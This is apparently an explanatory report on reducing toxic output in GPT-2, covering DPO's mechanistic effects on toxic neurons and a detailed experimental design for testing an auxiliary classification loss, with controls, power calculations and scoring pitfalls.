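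At the start of training, the two models are identical and σ(0) = 0.5. If β is 0.1 and the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to a slur in the toxic continuation, the slope with respect to the slur's raw score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.999, or about 0.05. That is 50 times the slope under unlikelihood training and five times the slope in the CRINGE example. DPO also doesn't require the model to write the slur by chance first, as reinforcement learning does.

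Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium. They first trained a linear classifier on the output of the model's last layer, using about 560,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier reached 94% accuracy without any change to GPT-2. That figure is less impressive if most of the comments were clean, but GPT-2 evidently already represented toxicity quite well. This weakens the case for an auxiliary loss whose main effect is better recognition of toxicity.

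They then used this classifier to produce the training pairs. For each of 24,576 Wikipedia prompts, GPT-2 wrote an ordinary continuation, and PPLM used the classifier to steer a second one towards toxicity. Training needed only about 6,000 of the pairs.

The test used 1,199 prompts chosen because they lead to extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Steering with the same classifier did nearly as well. When Lee and colleagues subtracted its weights from GPT-2's last layer while the model generated text, the score fell to 0.245 and perplexity rose to 23.6.

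### Does training remove toxic features or bypass them?

Lee and colleagues also examined what DPO had changed inside GPT-2. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons, 4,096 in the medium model. An active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, and some of these lists make swearwords or insults more likely. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 neurons whose lists most resembled the toxicity classifier's weights.

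DPO barely changed these lists. The toxic neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers altered their input. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues made seven of the neurons easier to activate by multiplying their input weights by ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about where it had started, and perplexity did not rise. DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic features without removing them.

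Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that DPO barely changes the weights but dispute the importance of the toxic neurons. When they set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original GPT-2 medium to their average activity after DPO, they reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect. In three newer models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, the figure was between 2.5% and 17%.

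The rest came from small shifts across nearly all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved the output away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied the changes in all the neurons that moved the output away from toxicity, GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.139, below DPO's 0.210. However, its F1 score, which measures overlap with human text, also fell, from 0.193 to 0.170.

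The two studies therefore disagree about how DPO suppresses abuse, but both suggest that the model keeps the ability to write it. Further fine-tuning could bring the abuse back. Lee and colleagues cite research in which as few as 100 examples undid a model's safety training. It is safer to fine-tune GPT-2 for its intended use before detoxifying it than after. Neither study examined a model trained with an auxiliary classification loss, so it is unknown whether such a loss changes toxic features more deeply than DPO does.

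### Current practice

By 2024, preference training was a common way to make language models safer. Lee and colleagues chose DPO partly because it was already widely used, and Yang and colleagues also call it popular. Villate-Castillo and colleagues modelled their use of PPO on ChatGPT's training. These methods can address many faults at once, since replies can be judged on accuracy or helpfulness as well as toxicity, and they don't require changes to the model's architecture.

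In the DPO and PPO experiments described here, the generator has no classification head. Auxiliary classification losses can still be useful for training a reward classifier, such as the one built by Faal and colleagues, because a better classifier should give the generator better training signals. The most recent direct test on a generator is less encouraging. Voronin and colleagues tried such a loss in 2025 for rewriting toxic sentences and left it out of their final system. Their result doesn't show whether leading AI companies use auxiliary losses in late 2026, since such a loss could be one small part of a much larger training process.

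## How can one test whether the added loss caused the reduction?

A developer with one GPU could answer much of this question by training five versions of a fine-tuned GPT-2 that differ only in the extra task. The most informative comparison is between a discrimination loss with real toxicity labels and the same loss with shuffled labels, because only the information in the labels differs. Detecting a fall in abusive outputs from 4% to 2% requires about 1,140 independent samples from each version.

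### Five versions of one model

All five versions start from the same GPT-2 and train for the same number of steps on the same ordinary text, in the same order. This text could be conversations like those the model will have. At each step, the program computes the language-modelling loss on a batch of this text. For versions B to E, it also draws an extra batch and adds the loss on that batch, multiplied by λ, before updating the parameters.

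| Version | Extra batch | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | True and false replies from the ordinary text | Next-sentence loss |
| C | Toxic and clean comments | Discrimination loss |
| D | The same comments with shuffled labels | Discrimination loss |
| E | Only the clean comments | Language-modelling loss |

In C and D, the comments enter only the discrimination loss, as in *DIRECTOR*.

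Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of abusive outputs without steering is 4.0% for A, 3.9% for B, 2.0% for C, 3.5% for D and 2.8% for E. C's share is 2 points lower than A's. Extra training on comments with meaningless labels lowered D's share by 0.5 points, so the other 1.5 points of C's reduction depend on the real labels. E used the labels only to remove toxic comments, and its share still fell by 1.2 points, so the discrimination loss reduces abusive outputs by 0.8 points more than filtering does. If E had also reached 2.0%, the developer would have no reason to add a classifier.

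### What the shuffled labels control for

For version D, the program randomly shuffles the labels among the comments once, before training. The share of toxic labels stays the same, but a label no longer carries any information about its comment.

*ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau et al., 2019) used a similar control on a network that detects malware. Training the network to predict extra facts about each file, such as how many antivirus vendors had flagged the file, cut missed threats by 42.6% at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. Predicting a random label brought no significant improvement. Predicting a second copy of the main label didn't either, so the gain did not come simply from larger weight updates at each training step.

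Other experiments have found gains that did not need correct labels. *A Study of Autoregressive Decoders for Multi-Tasking in Computer Vision* (2023) reports that extra text-reading tasks helped an image model, at best, about as much as a control task did. The effect can be larger in training with rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the score of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on one test, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, so a result on one family of models may not carry over to others.

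However, the shuffled version cannot replace the plain one. In *Leveraging Turn-taking Dynamics for Intent Recognition in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise what people in a group conversation want, and added the task of predicting how varied the turn-taking pattern was. On conversations with a receptionist robot, the added task raised BERT's score from 88.8 to about 92 out of 100, and the score of a related model, DeBERTa, from 80.7 to about 85.

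Shuffling the targets of the added task lowered BERT's score by 8.8 points, to about 5 points below the version with no added task. Comparing only with the shuffled version would have made the benefit look more than twice as large. Shuffling lowered DeBERTa's score by only 0.4 points, so about nine-tenths of its gain did not depend on correct targets, and comparing only with the version that had no added task would not have shown this.

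A network trained on shuffled labels still learns to fit them, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training can either help or hurt what the network learns afterwards. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that image networks can memorise random labels, so a falling training loss in version D does not show that its classifier has learned to recognise abuse. The developer should test that classifier on new comments, where it should do no better than chance.

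Version D may also disturb the shared layers more than C does, because the added loss keeps changing their weights while the classifier is wrong or unsure, though many of these changes cancel out. A developer with time for a sixth version could use labels that the model can learn but that are unrelated to abuse, such as whether a comment contains a number.

### Testing with the classifier off and on

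Versions B, C and D each have a classification head. The developer should test each version with the head off, to isolate the effect of training, and again with the head on. With the head on, C and D reweight each word as DIRECTOR does, while B writes several replies and the program keeps the one with the best next-sentence score. Steering with D's classifier is not expected to reduce abuse. If it does, the steering is probably lowering toxicity by damaging the text.

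The developer can also run A and C side by side and multiply A's word probabilities by the outputs of C's classifier. This combination differs from the full version C only in the token head, so comparing the two shows how much training reduced abusive text from the generator itself when the steering is equally good. The DIRECTOR experiments left that question open.

The token head also allows a test without sampling. The developer can take human-written passages that lead up to an insult and record the probability that each version of the model gives to the insult. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using probabilities directly where possible, because this removes the noise from random sampling. The test covers only the insults on the list, so it can supplement the generated samples but not replace them.

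### Choices to make before training

Trying many settings and reporting only the best result can make a version look better by chance. The developer should try the same few values of λ for each version, say 0.1, 0.3 and 1, on a separate set of prompts, and then run the final test once. C and D must use the same λ, because otherwise a difference between them could come from λ rather than the labels.

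Each version also needs several training runs with different seeds, the random numbers that set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the data. If the abuse rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 1.4 points with one run per version, so a 2-point fall could easily be chance. With five runs per version, the standard error is 0.6 points. That requires 25 training runs in total, which is feasible given that Castillo-López and colleagues used five seeds per setting and all their training and tuning took about 80 hours on one GPU.

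Sampling settings must be identical across versions. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. At a temperature of zero, GPT-2 always picks its most likely word, so a slur with a probability of 2% would never appear and every version would seem less abusive than it is.

The test should include both harmless and toxic prompts, with separate results for each, because a loss could reduce abuse after one kind and increase it after the other. The continuations should be longer than the usual 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that a word cut off at the end can look like a swearword, so they used longer continuations and removed the incomplete last sentence.

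### How many samples the test needs

With one continuation per prompt and separate prompts for each version, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two abuse rates. The value of z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 4% to 2%,

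n = 2.80² × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 samples per version

Generating these takes less than four minutes at 0.2 seconds per continuation, the speed that Gehman and colleagues measured for the smallest GPT-2. Detecting smaller effects takes far more samples, about 5,300 per version for a fall from 4% to 3%. Detecting a proportional fall of 8%, the tentative estimate for the next-sentence loss from the story experiment, takes about 57,000 per version, or a little over three hours of generation for each.

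The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but 25 continuations of one prompt are not. If a prompt breaks off just before a likely insult, many of its continuations will be abusive, and the tenth adds little to what the first nine showed. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research, called the design effect:

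design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

where k is the number of samples per prompt and ρ (rho) is the correlation between samples from the same prompt. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent samples they are worth.

| ρ | What 25 samples from one prompt are worth | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 46 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 112 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 265 |
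| 0.5 | 1.9 | 593 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,140 |

The GPT-2 figures given earlier suggest a correlation near 0.06 between samples from the same harmless prompt. If risk varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities, that value is consistent with both a 4.2% rate per sample and a toxicity probability of 48%. The two figures come from different experiments, though, so a small pilot run would give a better estimate. Ignoring the correlation can make the standard error much too small. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

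Giving every version the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because the developer can compare versions prompt by prompt. If ρ is 0.2 and the underlying abuse rates of two versions have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the number falls from 265 to about 157.

Making several comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of four p-values to be below 5%/4 = 1.25%, the next below 5%/3, and so on. Planning for the strictest threshold raises the number of independent samples needed from 1,140 to about 1,620. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that does power calculations, applies Holm's correction and computes intervals by resampling whole prompts.

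A non-significant result does not prove that the loss has no effect. If each version produces abuse in 4% of 1,140 independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends 1.6 percentage points either side of zero.

### Scoring the text

The classifier that scores the outputs should be trained on different data from the comments used to train GPT-2, unlike the one in the DIRECTOR experiments. This rules out Detoxify for anyone who uses Jigsaw's comments, because Detoxify was trained on them too. New users cannot get access to Perspective, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open classifiers with a fixed version, together with human labels where possible. They have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which a developer can use to compare another classifier with Perspective.

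Scoring errors make a real difference harder to detect. Suppose the scorer catches 80% of abusive texts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. True rates of 4% and 2% then appear as 4.2% and 2.6%, and the test needs about 2,040 independent samples per version instead of 1,140.

Human raters should judge a portion of the outputs without knowing which version of the model produced them. Welbl and colleagues collected 300 texts per setting, had at least three people rate each one, and let raters opt out of reading toxic text. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a single rater would not be enough.

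A random selection of 300 texts would contain only about six abusive ones at a rate of 2%. Welbl and colleagues therefore picked more texts with high toxicity scores and corrected for this afterwards. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs have high scores, and people rate 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,500. If they find 60 abusive texts in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is

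500 × 60/150 + 9,500 × 1/150 = 200 + 63 = 263 texts, or 2.6%

The one abusive text that the scorer missed represents 63 others, so the estimate is imprecise unless people also rate many low-scoring texts.

### Signs of false success

Shorter outputs alone can account for the entire reduction in abusive texts. If abuse is equally likely at every token, independently of the others, and 4% of 40-token texts contain some, then 1 − √0.96 = 2.0% of 20-token texts do. Training that only halved the length of the texts would therefore roughly halve the share containing abuse. The developer should compare average lengths with and without the added loss, then repeat the scoring on texts cut to the same length.

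Generic replies such as "I'm sorry you feel that way" are harder to spot because they are polite, fluent and almost always safe. Researchers can show raters a reply with its real prompt and a different one, and ask which prompt it answers. If raters are right only about half the time, the replies fit other prompts about as well as their own. A program can also count how many outputs open with the same few words and search for long phrases copied from the training text. Copying is a particular risk for version E, which is trained directly to predict the clean comments.

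A drop in swearing may leave most of the abuse in place. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from using a list of offensive words, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%. The developer should therefore count swearwords and, separately, have people judge how much of the text is abusive. If only the swearing has fallen, the model has probably learned to avoid certain words while still insulting people.

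Finally, the improvement should hold on prompts from a new source. In the maths experiments, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer test. One suspected cause is that the model had already seen the older problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. GPT-2 may likewise have seen some of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, because they come from OpenWebText, which overlaps with its training data. Using text published after 2019 avoids this problem. The new test also needs a full-sized sample, since a small one could miss a real effect.
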